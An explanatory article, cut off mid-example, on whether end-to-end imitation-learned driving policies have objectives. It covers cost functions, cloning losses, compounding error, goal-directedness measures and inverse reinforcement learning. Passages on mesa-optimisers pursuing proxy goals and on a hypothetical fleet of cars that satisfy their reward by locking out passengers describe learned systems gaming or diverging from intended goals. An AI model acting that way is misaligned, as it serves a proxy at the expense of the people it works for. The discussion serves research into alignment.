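# What counts as an objective in end-to-end imitation-learned driving systems

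## How does a car learn to drive by copying people, and where would a goal normally be written?

A self-driving car turns what its sensors register into steering, acceleration and braking, many times a second. In the conventional design, one program detects the road and the objects on it, another predicts how other road users will move, and a third, the planner, chooses a path. An end-to-end system does the whole job with one neural network, or with several that engineers train together. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 270 papers, defines such a system as a fully differentiable program that takes in raw sensor data and outputs a plan or control commands. "Differentiable" here means that training can trace an error in the output back through every stage and adjust each stage to reduce it.

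The function this training produces is the driving policy. Developers often train policies by imitation learning. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, they record people driving and adjust the network until its output matches what the people did in the same situations. The resulting policy can drive well even though nobody has written down what it should achieve, so it is unclear whether it has an objective, in what sense, and how anyone could check. These questions are much easier to answer for the conventional design.

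### Passing a parked van with a written cost function

Suppose a delivery van stands partly in the car's lane on a two-way street. The car can wait behind it or swing out and pass. A conventional planner generates candidate paths, scores each one with a cost function, and takes the cheapest. In the planner that Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner*, describe, the cost of a path $f$ has three parts:

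$$C_{total}(f) = C_{smooth}(f) + C_{obs}(f) + C_{guidance}(f)$$

The smoothness term penalises abrupt changes of heading and curvature, with a separate weight on each. The guidance term grows with the squared distance from an ideal line, usually the centre of the lane. The obstacle term is zero while the car stays beyond a set distance from the van, rises as the car comes closer, and jumps to a very large value inside a safety buffer. Together, the three terms produce a path that leaves the centre line early, clears the van and returns gradually. If the car passes too close, an engineer can increase the distance at which the obstacle term starts to rise, knowing beforehand which way the path will move.

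Whether to pass at all is a trade between safety and progress, and a planner can hold that trade in a few numbers. Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, choose between the paths that two different planners propose, using a score in which higher is better. Its core is a weighted average of time to collision, progress along the route and comfort, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$S = \frac{7\,S_{ttc} + 5\,S_{prog} + 2\,S_{comf}}{14}$$

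Further factors reduce the score for collisions, leaving the road, driving against traffic and standing still. The table below sets those factors to 1 and uses invented sub-scores for the van. The last column shows the result if an engineer cuts the weight on progress from 5 to 1.

| Candidate path | Time to collision | Progress | Comfort | Score, weights 7, 5, 2 | Score, weights 7, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
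| Wait behind the van | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Pass, road empty | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Pass, car oncoming | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.47 |

With the published weights, the car passes when the road is empty and waits when another car is coming, but with the lower weight on progress it waits in both cases. The weights also set the trade-off between progress and time to collision. Time to collision counts only up to three seconds, so a gain of 0.14 on the progress scale offsets a loss of 0.3 seconds.

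*From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions* (2026) describes another planner, which weights collision at 100, clearance at 10, and progress and comfort at 1 each. Fifty metres of progress earn one unit, so a predicted collision outweighs five kilometres of progress. A car can cover only a small fraction of that distance in the few seconds such a planner looks ahead, so the weights in effect forbid collisions.

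The formula may still fail to capture the intended goal, meaning what the developer wants the car to achieve. The weights may be poor, and a planner cannot choose a path that it never generated. One of the two planners in *Mosaic* considers only fifteen paths, which combine five target speeds with three positions in the lane. Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, describes the kind of case that led Tesla to drop hand-written rules. A rule against driving through puddles conflicts with a rule against entering the oncoming lane when a puddle fills the car's own lane, and the right choice depends on oncoming traffic and how far ahead the car can see. Still, developers know where a written cost function is in the software, and the planner evaluates it every time it plans.

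### The loss that cloning minimises

Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, trained a network at the chip maker NVIDIA on about 72 hours of driving. Each example paired a camera image $o_i$ with a steering command $a_i$, normally the one the human driver gave at that moment. Training looked for the network settings $\theta$ that make the average squared mismatch as small as possible:

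$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\pi_\theta(o_i) - a_i\big)^2$$

Here $\pi_\theta(o_i)$ is the policy's steering command for the same image, and $L$ is the training loss. Later systems add terms for throttle and brake, or compare whole planned paths, but the loss keeps the same form.

This formula has no term for vans, lanes or collisions. If the recorded drivers left a metre when they passed parked vans, a well-trained policy will tend to leave about a metre, and the formula would be the same if they had left ten centimetres. The squared error also penalises a steering error towards the van exactly as much as an equal error away from it, though only the error towards the van can end in a crash.

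The loss also differs from a cost function in that it is used only during training, to set the network's parameters (about 250,000 in NVIDIA's case). The car could not compute it while driving itself, because there would be no human command to compare with its own. An engineer who wants this car to leave more room around vans has no cost-function weight to raise, so they have to change the examples, retrain, and see what happens. There is also no obvious component to inspect. Bojarski and colleagues point out that end-to-end training leaves no clean break between the parts of the network that detect road features and the parts that steer.

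The developers' intentions shape the result through the training data. The NVIDIA team wanted lane following, so they kept only footage in which the driver stayed in a lane, and they included extra footage of curves to counter a bias towards driving straight.

### Open loop, closed loop and compounding error

There are two ways to test such a policy, and they can give very different results. In open-loop testing, the policy receives recorded situations and an evaluator compares its output with what the human did. The next image always comes from the recording, whatever the policy outputs. In closed-loop testing, on a road or in a simulator, the policy's actions change what happens next. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares open-loop simulation to stepping into a video replay, where the surrounding traffic moves but does not react to the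 car.

Le Large and colleagues report that PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, scores 92.84 out of 100 in closed loop on nuPlan, a standard planning benchmark, but performs very poorly in open loop. They also report that replaying the human's recorded drive, which is imitation with no error, scores 93.53 when the other cars replay their recordings too, and 80.32 when the other cars react to it. The reacting cars follow a simple car-following formula, so some of the drop may come from the simulator. Even so, a perfect copy of the human's path works well only while the rest of the scene matches the recording.

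A cloned policy soon departs from the driving it was trained on, because its own errors move the car. *Imitation Learning*, written by the founder of comma.ai under the name geohot, describes the driver-assistance company's first steering model. The model reached a very low loss on driving held back from training, but on a highway it lasted perhaps ten seconds before it drifted to one side of the lane. Each small steering error shifted the car slightly, so the next image differed slightly from anything a human driver would have produced, and the next error added to the last. In practice the errors were nearly always correlated, so they pushed the car the same way instead of cancelling out.

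Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how much a policy's errors can compound. Suppose a policy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step in situations like those in its data. If errors didn't affect later steps, a drive of $T$ steps would contain $\varepsilon T$ errors on average. But one error can carry the car into a situation that the data do not cover, and in the worst case the policy then errs at every remaining step. An error at step $t$ can therefore lead to up to $T - t$ more. Summed over all steps, this gives roughly $\varepsilon T^2/2$ errors, so the worst-case number of errors grows with the square of the length of the drive.

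A realistic value of $T$ comes from Kieto (2026), *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, a report on a small cloned policy in a driving simulator. At 20 decisions a second, $T$ is 1,200 for a one-minute drive. With one error in 10,000 decisions, the first calculation gives 0.12 errors a minute and the second gives 72.

That second figure is an upper bound, and real policies can stay far below it. Kieto's own policy drove for hours without a collision, but it was alone on the simulated road and received lane positions from the simulator's map. The only evidence for this result is the author's own observations.

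Two early remedies for drift added part of a written goal to the copying. Bojarski and colleagues added images that showed the road as if the car had slid sideways or turned, and labelled each with the steering that would bring it back to the right position within two seconds. Comma.ai subtracted a correction based on a second network's estimate of where the lane was. In both systems, the corrections came from engineers' specification of where the car ought to be, rather than from a human driver. Bojarski and colleagues put that specification in the training labels, and Comma.ai put it in the control formula.

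### From ALVINN to cars on sale

Pomerleau's 1988 paper *ALVINN* described a small network at Carnegie Mellon University that steered a converted van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. He trained this first version on 1,200 artificial road images, each labelled with the curvature that would bring the vehicle to the centre of the road seven metres ahead, so the target came from a formula rather than a person. In his follow-up, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, the network learned to control the van from a human driver's reactions in under five minutes. Pomerleau had already warned in the first paper that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, and that training also had to include examples of recovering from mistakes.

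ALVINN had trouble at forks. It could output two widely different directions at once, one for each branch, and swing between them. The picture of a fork doesn't show where the passenger wants to go, so better vision would not have helped. NVIDIA's 2016 network, which revived the approach on modern hardware, steered for about 98% of a typical drive in New Jersey, but that figure leaves out lane changes and turns from one road to another. Later systems commonly take a route command as an extra input.

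End-to-end driving is now a commercial technology. In February 2026, Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, described a single network that takes in video from eight cameras, navigation instructions, sound and the car's speed, and puts out the next steering and acceleration commands. Tesla runs it in its customers' cars and in a robotaxi service in Austin with no safety monitor on board. The London company Wayve licenses an end-to-end system to carmakers, though much of this business is still on order. Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026) reports that Nissan plans to install the system in a people-mover in the year to March 2028, and that Stellantis robotaxis are to carry it on Uber's network. *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars* (Lambert, 2026) reports a production agreement with a two-year horizon.

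Waymo, with more than 200 million driverless miles, belongs on the list, although it declines to rely on an end-to-end model alone. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model with distinct components through which error signals pass from end to end during training. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), the company's head of onboard software described competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems as a risk. The disagreement is partly about what "end-to-end" means. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov says the term names a way of training, which a system with several modules can use.

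### Few deployed systems only imitate

End-to-end systems can be trained with rewards as well as by copying people. Elluswamy describes learning the actions that the human took "or whatever optimized the reward", and Waymo trains its policy partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards and penalizes what the policy does in simulation. A reward is a written score, so reinforcement learning brings back some of what the cost function used to contain.

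Other additions specify less of what the car should achieve. The route command sets the destination but not how to drive there. Auxiliary losses train the network to describe the scene as well as drive through it, for example by listing objects or reconstructing the street in three dimensions. These losses penalise wrong descriptions, so they don't set a preference between waiting and passing. Chen and colleagues also cover a hybrid in which the network learns a cost function from human driving and a conventional search then picks the path with the lowest cost. An engineer can find a cost in such a system, but its values come from the data.

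Many systems also check the policy's output before the car acts on it. Waymo has a separate onboard layer that can reject a proposed path. 日経ビジネス's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a report on an industry summit in Japan, describes NVIDIA's design, in which a conventional planner and a learned one each propose a path and another layer selects between them. For the car behind the parked van, such a check can rule out paths that pass too close. Among the paths it allows, the policy's training still determines how much room the car gives the van and how long the car waits.

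Such a car can therefore have an objective to a greater or lesser degree, and the driving it copies is no longer always human. Waymo used to rely heavily on data from manual driving, but its driverless mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage. A second model, the Critic, flags poor driving in the driverless record, and Waymo generates better alternatives and trains the policy on them. The newest version therefore partly imitates the driving of earlier versions, corrected for the faults Waymo tuned the Critic to catch.

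## What could "objective" mean for a policy that was only trained to imitate?

Suppose a cloned policy passes a parked van, leaving about a metre of clearance. Its "objective" could mean any of five things, and the answer depends on which is meant, even for this one manoeuvre.

| What "objective" refers to | The answer for the car passing the van |
|---|---|
| The training loss | Match what the recorded driver did |
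| The intended goal of the developers | Get past safely, without holding up traffic or alarming the passenger |
| The implied reward, worked out from the driving | Any formula under which a metre is the best gap |
| A goal inside the network | Whatever score the network computes to compare possible paths, if it compares any |
| A goal that an observer ascribes in order to predict the driving | Make progress and keep clear of obstacles |

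### The training loss

The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes the main objective of an imitation-learning model as replicating the expert's behaviour. This reading is appealing because the loss is written in the training code, and anyone with the code and the data can compute it without interpreting anything.

One recent planner takes imitation about as far as it goes. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*, trained a small network by reinforcement learning in a simulator, with a reward that scored how closely the car followed a recorded human drive. At each step $t$ the reward was

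$$r_t = \alpha_3 \exp\!\left(-\alpha_1 \frac{\delta_t}{\kappa_t + \epsilon}\right) + (1-\alpha_3)\exp\!\left(-\alpha_2\,|v_t - v_t^{\text{expert}}|\right)$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the distance between the car and the human's recorded position, $\kappa_t$ is the distance the human covered in that step, and $v_t$ and $v_t^{\text{expert}}$ are the two speeds. The $\alpha$s are constants, and the small $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero when the human stands still. If $\alpha_1 = 1$ and the human moved one metre in the step, a car half a metre off the human's position gets a position score of 0.61, whether the error is towards the van or away from it. If the human was moving twice as fast, the same error gets a score of 0.78.

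The set-up is not purely imitation, because a simulated drive ends with a fixed penalty if the car hits something, leaves the drivable area or strays far from the human's path. Canevaro and colleagues present these conditions as limits on where the reward makes sense, since the other road users only replay their recorded movements. But the penalty also discourages collisions, so training still includes a small written goal.

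On nuPlan with reacting traffic, the same network scored 32.36 when trained by behavior cloning and 86.51 when trained with the DriveMLP reward. Both methods use human driving as the target, but cloning trains the network to match the human's action in the situations the human faced, while the reward trains it to match the human's path from wherever the car has ended up. Imitating a driver can therefore mean at least two different training objectives.

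In either case, "minimise imitation error" describes what the training procedure does to the network, and the trained car need not pursue it. On a new drive, DriveMLP has no recorded human path to match, and NVIDIA's car had no human command to match. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) points out that once training ends, a learned algorithm's output no longer depends on the objective that selected it. The paper distinguishes what a system is optimised for from what it optimises. For example, a designer shapes a bottle cap to keep water in a bottle, but the cap runs no search for ways to hold water.

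A car that did pursue low imitation error would also drive oddly, seeking out roads where human driving is easy to predict, such as empty motorways. Cloning does not train the network to do this, because the recordings determine which situation comes next and the network's output affects only its score on the current one.

The main weakness of treating the training loss as the objective is that the loss does not determine how the car drives. In *Sequence of Expert*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained planners with the same architecture and data but different random seeds. The planners' imitation losses were nearly indistinguishable, yet their closed-loop performance differed substantially, and each did better than the others in some kinds of scene. The best closed-loop scores often came before the loss had finished falling. If the loss were the objective, these planners would share one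 objective and achieve it about equally well, even though some fail where others succeed.

### The intended goal

In Li and colleagues' formulation, training minimises the imitation loss, but they judge the policy by its total reward for safety, progress and comfort over a whole drive. They add that this reward is not directly accessible in imitation learning. It represents what the developers want, and without something like it, nobody could call a crash a failure or fault a policy that perfectly copied a reckless driver.

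The evidence for an intended goal comes from the requirements developers write, the footage they keep, the tests they run before release and the behaviour they go back to fix. Because the goal belongs to the developers, it stays the same whichever random seed they use, so it cannot explain why policies trained with different seeds drive differently.

Such a goal is also hard to state completely. In *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020) imagine a fleet of cars that keep learning on real roads from a sensible-looking reward that penalises accidents, driving below the legal speed, and jerky movement. One day all the cars stop. The passengers get out, the doors lock, and the cars drive off smoothly at exactly the legal speed. The designers had not specified that people should be able to use the service.

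### The implied reward

An observer can also start from the driving and look for a reward function under which it would be optimal. Because this requires only observations of the driving, a regulator could in principle do it for any car without the developers' cooperation.

But some such function always exists. Hubinger and colleagues call the recovered function the behavioural objective, and note that even a bottle cap has one, which assigns 1 to doing what the bottle cap does and 0 to anything else. How far driving data can narrow the choice to a more informative function is a mathematical question.

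### A goal inside the network

When people ask what a car is trying to do, they often mean an objective that it uses while driving. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high under an objective function represented inside it. A conventional planner with a written cost function is an optimiser by design, but a neural network could become one through training without anyone intending it. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser and its internal objective a mesa-objective.

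An internal goal of this kind would both summarise and explain the driving, and we could use it to predict what the car does in unfamiliar situations. It might also differ from the goal that training rewarded. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a network rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. A network that searches for ways to reach red things would score perfectly in those mazes, but in a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, it would head for the red objects instead of the doors.

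Whether training would produce such a search depends partly on how varied the task is, and Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model of this. Let $P$ be the total optimisation that training can supply, measured by how many times it halves the set of candidate policies. Let $N$ be the number of distinct situations, $x$ the amount of search the network does for itself in each one, and $f(x)$ the cost of training a network that can do that much. Training then favours the $x$ that maximises

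$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $P$ is 1,000 and a network that supplies 5 units of search takes 500 of that to train. With 10 situations, ready-made responses give 100 units per situation and the searching network gives 55. With 1,000 situations, ready-made responses give 1 unit per situation and the searching network gives 5.5.

The variety of streets favours search. So does training on human driving, because Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network that predicts people may need some of the mechanisms people use to pursue goals. But a car must produce a new command many times a second, and they expect limits on computing time to favour ready-made responses. They say their model rests on questionable simplifications, and in 2019 they had arguments but no clear examples.

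Researchers have since found examples in games. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban forms internal plans, and that altering those plans changed its moves. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends earlier evidence of look-ahead in a chess network. Thinking ahead matters far more in both games than in lane keeping, so these results show that training can produce internal planning, but not that it is likely to do so in a car.

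The evidence has to come from inside the network, since two systems can behave alike while only one of them searches. The definition also leaves some cases unclear, such as a network that computes its distance from the van and steers by it without ever comparing two paths. It isn't obvious whether that distance counts as a goal.

### Can a system that learns from recordings scheme?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a reason to worry less. They call a misalignment strategic if the learner changes the distribution of situations in the world while optimising its reward, as the cars with the locked doors do. They call it agnostic if the learner only fits a fixed distribution and using the result later causes harm. Their examples of agnostic harm include binge viewing after Netflix improved its recommendations, and social unrest after self-driving cars put professional drivers out of work. They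 argue that most machine learning in use in 2020 could produce only agnostic misalignment, and they prove a theorem for "learning from data", which includes behaviour cloning.

The proof treats training as an environment that draws a recorded example at random at each step. The learner outputs an answer and receives the negative of the loss as its reward. A verifier, meaning an ideal judge of human interests, classifies the sequence of examples as acceptable or catastrophic. The learner's answers don't influence which examples are drawn, so the verifier sees the same distribution whatever the learner does, and if the recordings were acceptable, they stay acceptable.

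The proof depends on the data being fixed. The data are fixed when a team clones a policy from stored recordings, but not for DriveMLP, where the network's output moves the car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat learning in a simulator as a separate case, and consider it safe only if a human who watches the simulated drives can recognise a bad one. They call reinforcement learning in the real world categorically unsafe. Waymo trains new policies on corrected driving by earlier ones, which falls somewhere in between. Each training run may use fixed data, but over several versions the policies help determine what the data contain.

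The verifier also receives situations but not actions. In the driving case, it would receive the camera images and the human's steering but never the network's steering, so a network that steered into every parked van would pass as easily as a careful one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that leaving out actions loses no generality. That is reasonable on a road, where an action's effects show up in later situations, but actions have no effects in their miniature world. The theorem therefore provides no assurance about how the car drives.

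The theorem also concerns the training procedure rather than the trained policy. Once the policy is on the road, its output does change what happens next, and the proof doesn't show whether the trained network contains a search of the kind Hubinger and colleagues describe. It does show that a training procedure that works through stored recordings cannot improve its score by changing the traffic. This result covers less of the industry than it did in 2020, now that Tesla and Waymo both describe training with rewards.

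### A goal ascribed from outside

The remaining candidate does not depend on what is inside the network. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) considers a person playing chess against a computer. The player could predict the computer's moves from the physics of its circuits, from its program, or by working out the best move for something that aims to win. Dennett calls these the physical, design and intentional stances. He wrote that the best chess computers were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the program, so the intentional stance was the one that worked. He regards the choice of stance as pragmatic, and ascribes beliefs and desires to the computer because doing so yields good predictions, without claiming that it really has them.

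The same reasoning suits a cloned policy. Nobody can tell from millions of weights whether the car will pass the van, but "it will pass if there is room, because it is heading for the station and avoiding collisions" is quick to work out and probably right. The evidence for an ascribed goal is that it predicts what the car does, especially in scenes unlike those that suggested the goal. Dennett also points out that such predictions assume an optimal design, so they fail wherever the design is flawed, and with cars those cases matter most. Asking what the recorded drivers would have done may predict a cloned car's behavior better than asking what would be safest, because training selected for the human's action.

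In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett argues that we should attribute a goal to a system only when doing so captures something that a description of its mechanism misses. A single mechanism explains everything a thermostat does, so attributing a goal to it adds little. An animal gets food in many ways, in response to many different cues, and a physiological description would miss what those behaviours have in common. A car that only steers back to the centre of its lane is like the thermostat, while one that avoids a van by steering, braking or waiting, depending on the traffic, is closer to the animal.

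Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice of stance into a calculation. A device description is a rule from inputs to outputs. An agent description is a goal, plus the assumption that the system mostly acts well towards it. Let $M_d$ be the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the device descriptions on a list, and $M_g$ the same for a list of goals. With even odds at the start,

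$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

One test of this used a marker moving around a small grid with four balloons. When the marker went straight to one balloon, the agent description was more than 900 times as probable as the device description. When it simply turned at every wall, the device description was more probable.

The calculation uses only behaviour, so it doesn't matter that the weights are frozen. Orseau and colleagues note that the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo reacts to the board without searching, yet still invites the description "it wants to win". A car driven by a cloned policy could qualify as an agent in the same way. But the result depends on what the observer puts on the two lists. If "steer towards the middle of the lane" is among the device rules, NVIDIA's 2016 network looks like the thermostat, which Orseau and colleagues place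 on the borderline. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) also points out that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small grids.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this approach considers only what a system does, so a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe might count as an agent. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A mouse is an agent because it will change direction if it learns that the cheese has moved. If someone swaps a heater for a cooler, the thermostat carries on as before, so it is not an agent by itself. The thermostat together with its designers is one, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the swap.

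Suppose a mechanic reverses the car's steering, so that a command to go left turns it right. A frozen policy still gives the same command for the same input, and may well hit the van. On this definition the car alone has no objective, and Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about most policies trained by reinforcement learning. They attribute goal-directedness to the policy together with the process that created it.

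Suppose an imitation-trained car is altered so that it responds differently to steering commands. If engineers cloned the old commands again, they would get much the same policy, because the loss compares the policy's commands with the recorded ones and doesn't measure how the car responds. To change the policy, people would have to drive the altered car, adapt to it, and supply new recordings. With the DriveMLP reward, the engineers could keep the old recordings and retrain in a simulator of the altered car. Training would then find new commands, because the reward depends on where the car ends up.

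MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a score, maximum-entropy goal-directedness. The observer proposes a utility function $U$ and imagines a policy that pursues it with a certain sharpness $\beta$ but is otherwise as random as possible. The score measures how much better this imagined policy $\pi_\beta$ predicts the real policy $\pi$ than pure chance does. For one decision $D$ among $n$ options in situation $S$, it is

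$$\max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(D \mid S) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse with cheese on one side. The mouse scores 0.69 if it always goes to the cheese, 0.19 if it does so 80% of the time, and 0 if it moves at random. A car choosing between the clear and blocked sides of a van would get the same scores for choosing the clear side at those rates. A car that always chose the blocked side would also score 0.69, because the score measures how systematic the behaviour is and does not distinguish seeking the clear side from avoiding it unless the observer adds a sign.

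This measure also works on a policy with frozen weights, but recorded drives are not enough to compute it, because the observer must be able to run different policies in the environment. For a car, that means using a simulator. The score depends on the scene, too. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid, the score for reaching it fell, because more policies would have reached it anyway. For the same reason, "avoid collisions" would score close to zero on an empty road.

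The observer also chooses which outcomes to measure. If the set of utility functions is flexible enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for aiming at its own actions, which is the same objective the bottle cap had. The score applies only to the situations tested, and two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early difference leads them to different places.

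Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that no such measure is objective. On their account, a score shows how well a formal model fits a system. One of their arguments concerns how finely to specify a goal. For example, the same car could be described as avoiding vans, large objects, or whatever the recorded drivers avoided. They also show that exact modelling becomes intractable when several agents respond to one another, as drivers do. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) likewise allows the same system to be interpreted as an agent in many ways, and casts doubt on whether anyone can distinguish agents from non-agents, even in principle.

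These are good reasons to distrust a single number for how goal-directed a car is, but they are weaker objections to comparing two stated goals. If "keep clear of vans" and "keep clear of large objects" predict different driving past a parked skip, an engineer can set up the skip and see how the car drives. The engineer doesn't first have to settle what an agent is. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) describes long-standing disagreement over that question, even in the case of thermostats.

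### A conditional distribution and nothing more

A sceptic can turn down all five candidates. On the deflationary view, a policy gives a probability for each action in light of what the car has sensed so far, and the word "objective" has nothing further to name. A result in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) gives this view a formal basis. Suppose training maximises the probability of the recorded actions perfectly, and the network is flexible enough to represent the demonstrators' own policy. Then the trained policy is

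$$\pi^*(a \mid h) = p_\mu(a \mid h)$$

for almost every history $h$ that the data cover. The right-hand side is the probability with which the demonstrators took action $a$ after that history.

If 70% of the recorded drivers waited behind the van and 30% moved out to pass, the policy passes 30% of the time. Perhaps some drivers were in a hurry and others weren't, but the policy can reproduce the proportions without containing any one driver's goal. Squared error, the loss that Bojarski and colleagues used, is instead minimised by the average. If the drivers who passed moved out by 1.2 metres and the rest stayed put, a policy that minimises squared error in sideways position moves out by 0.36 metres, which no driver did.

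For situations well covered by the recordings, this description is complete, and a goal would add nothing to its predictions. But being able to write a policy as a conditional distribution doesn't show that it has no objective. A conventional planner also turns sensor input into paths, so it could be written the same way, even though it has a cost function in its code. The equation specifies what a perfectly trained network outputs but not how it computes that output. A network might match the drivers' frequencies by representing something like a hurried driver's goal and planning from there.

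The equation also doesn't cover histories outside the data, which a cloned car reaches through its own errors. For those histories, "it does what the drivers did" predicts nothing, while a claim about the car's goal, or about the cue it follows, can be right or wrong. The deflationary view is therefore a reasonable starting assumption for a cloned policy, and anyone who claims the car has a goal should be able to name a scene where that goal predicts something the recorded frequencies do not.

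## Does copying human driving imply a hidden reward function?

Drivers who brake at a yellow light weigh avoiding a crash or a fine against getting home sooner, and how often they brake depends on how much weight they give each. A policy that copies their driving accurately should reproduce the effects of that weighing, so perhaps someone could calculate the weights from the policy's output. This is the best reason to think that a cloned policy has a reward function even though nobody wrote one.

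In *AI Alignment*, Drew Bagnell (2024) describes how the self-driving truck company Aurora trains a function to score possible trajectories so that the one the human drove comes out as the most probable. Aurora then uses this function to favor trajectories with higher scores. Bagnell calls probabilities and rewards "different sides of the same coin". If that is right, a network that has learned how probable each human action is has also learned a reward, whether or not its developers think of it that way.

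The equivalence depends on a particular model of how people choose, which Bagnell helped to develop in 2008.

### From probabilities to rewards

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues wanted to predict the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward that would explain observed behaviour.

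Ziebart and colleagues described each route by 22 counts, such as miles on interstates and the number of left turns. They wanted a model whose average counts matched those of the real drivers, but many different probability distributions over routes would do that. They chose the one with maximum entropy, meaning the most random one that still matches, so that the model contains no preference the counts don't require. It has the form

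$$P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z}$$

where $f_\zeta$ is the list of counts for route $\zeta$, $\theta$ is a list of weights, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponent $\theta \cdot f_\zeta$ is the route's reward. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as likely.

The team fitted the weights to trips by 25 drivers, from a data set covering more than 100,000 miles. On trips not used for fitting, the model's most likely route overlapped with the real one for 79% of the distance, compared with 72% for a model based on travel time alone. The weights were also interpretable. When converted into seconds, they included a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds per road segment, which counts against routes made up of many short streets. We can therefore use a reward inferred from driving to predict new trips and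 learn something about the drivers.

For a single choice with no later consequences, converting a driver's probabilities into rewards is simple. If a driver brakes with probability 0.7 and drives on with probability 0.3, the reward for braking is higher by $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. Most driving decisions do have later consequences, which make the reward much harder to determine.

### Why an implied reward always exists

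Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), worked out which rewards fit a given policy when actions affect what happens next. In state $s$ the driver takes action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and moves to a new state $s'$. The driver maximises total reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, and the number $\lambda$ sets the size of that bonus. A discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. Let $v(s)$ be the total, including bonuses, that the driver can expect from state $s$ onwards. The best policy is then

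$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\!\left(\frac{r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')] - v(s)}{\lambda}\right)$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$$

Someone who knows the reward can calculate $v$, but watching the driving reveals only $\pi$. Cao and colleagues prove that any function $v$ is consistent with $\pi$. If we choose a $v$ and compute $r$ from the formula, the reward for an action plus the discounted value of where it leads is $\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s)$. In this model, we get the value of a state by dividing that quantity by $\lambda$, exponentiating, summing over all actions, and multiplying the logarithm of the sum by $\lambda$. Since the probabilities $\pi(a \mid s)$ add up to 1, the result is $v(s)$. The $v$ we chose is therefore the correct value function for $r$, and $\pi$ is the optimal policy.

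So every policy that gives each action a nonzero probability has an implied reward, and a different one for every choice of $v$. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward function consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy fixes only $n(k-1)$ of them, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, which leaves $n$ numbers free, one for each situation the car can be in. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't determine these, since the proof already assumes perfect knowledge of the policy.

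We can infer even less about a hidden reward function from a network like NVIDIA's 2016 model, which outputs one steering command and no probabilities. A reward function like the bottle cap's always fits its behavior, and Cao and colleagues note that the reward for the chosen action can be any positive number.

### Two rewards for one yellow light

Suppose a policy brakes at a yellow light with probability 0.7. On a dry road, the car always stops if the policy brakes and always goes through the light if it doesn't. Let $\lambda = \gamma = 1$, which is valid in the formula if the drive ends soon after the light.

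For reward A, let $v = 0$ everywhere. The reward for braking is $\log 0.7 = -0.36$, and the reward for driving on is $\log 0.3 = -1.20$. For reward B, let $v = 2$ when the car has stopped and 0 everywhere else. The reward for braking becomes $\log 0.7 - 2 = -2.36$, and being stopped is worth 2. The reward for driving on stays at $-1.20$.

If the same driver is on ice, braking stops the car half the time and otherwise leaves it sliding through the junction. Each action's score is its reward plus the average value of the states it can lead to. The probability of braking is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the actions' scores.

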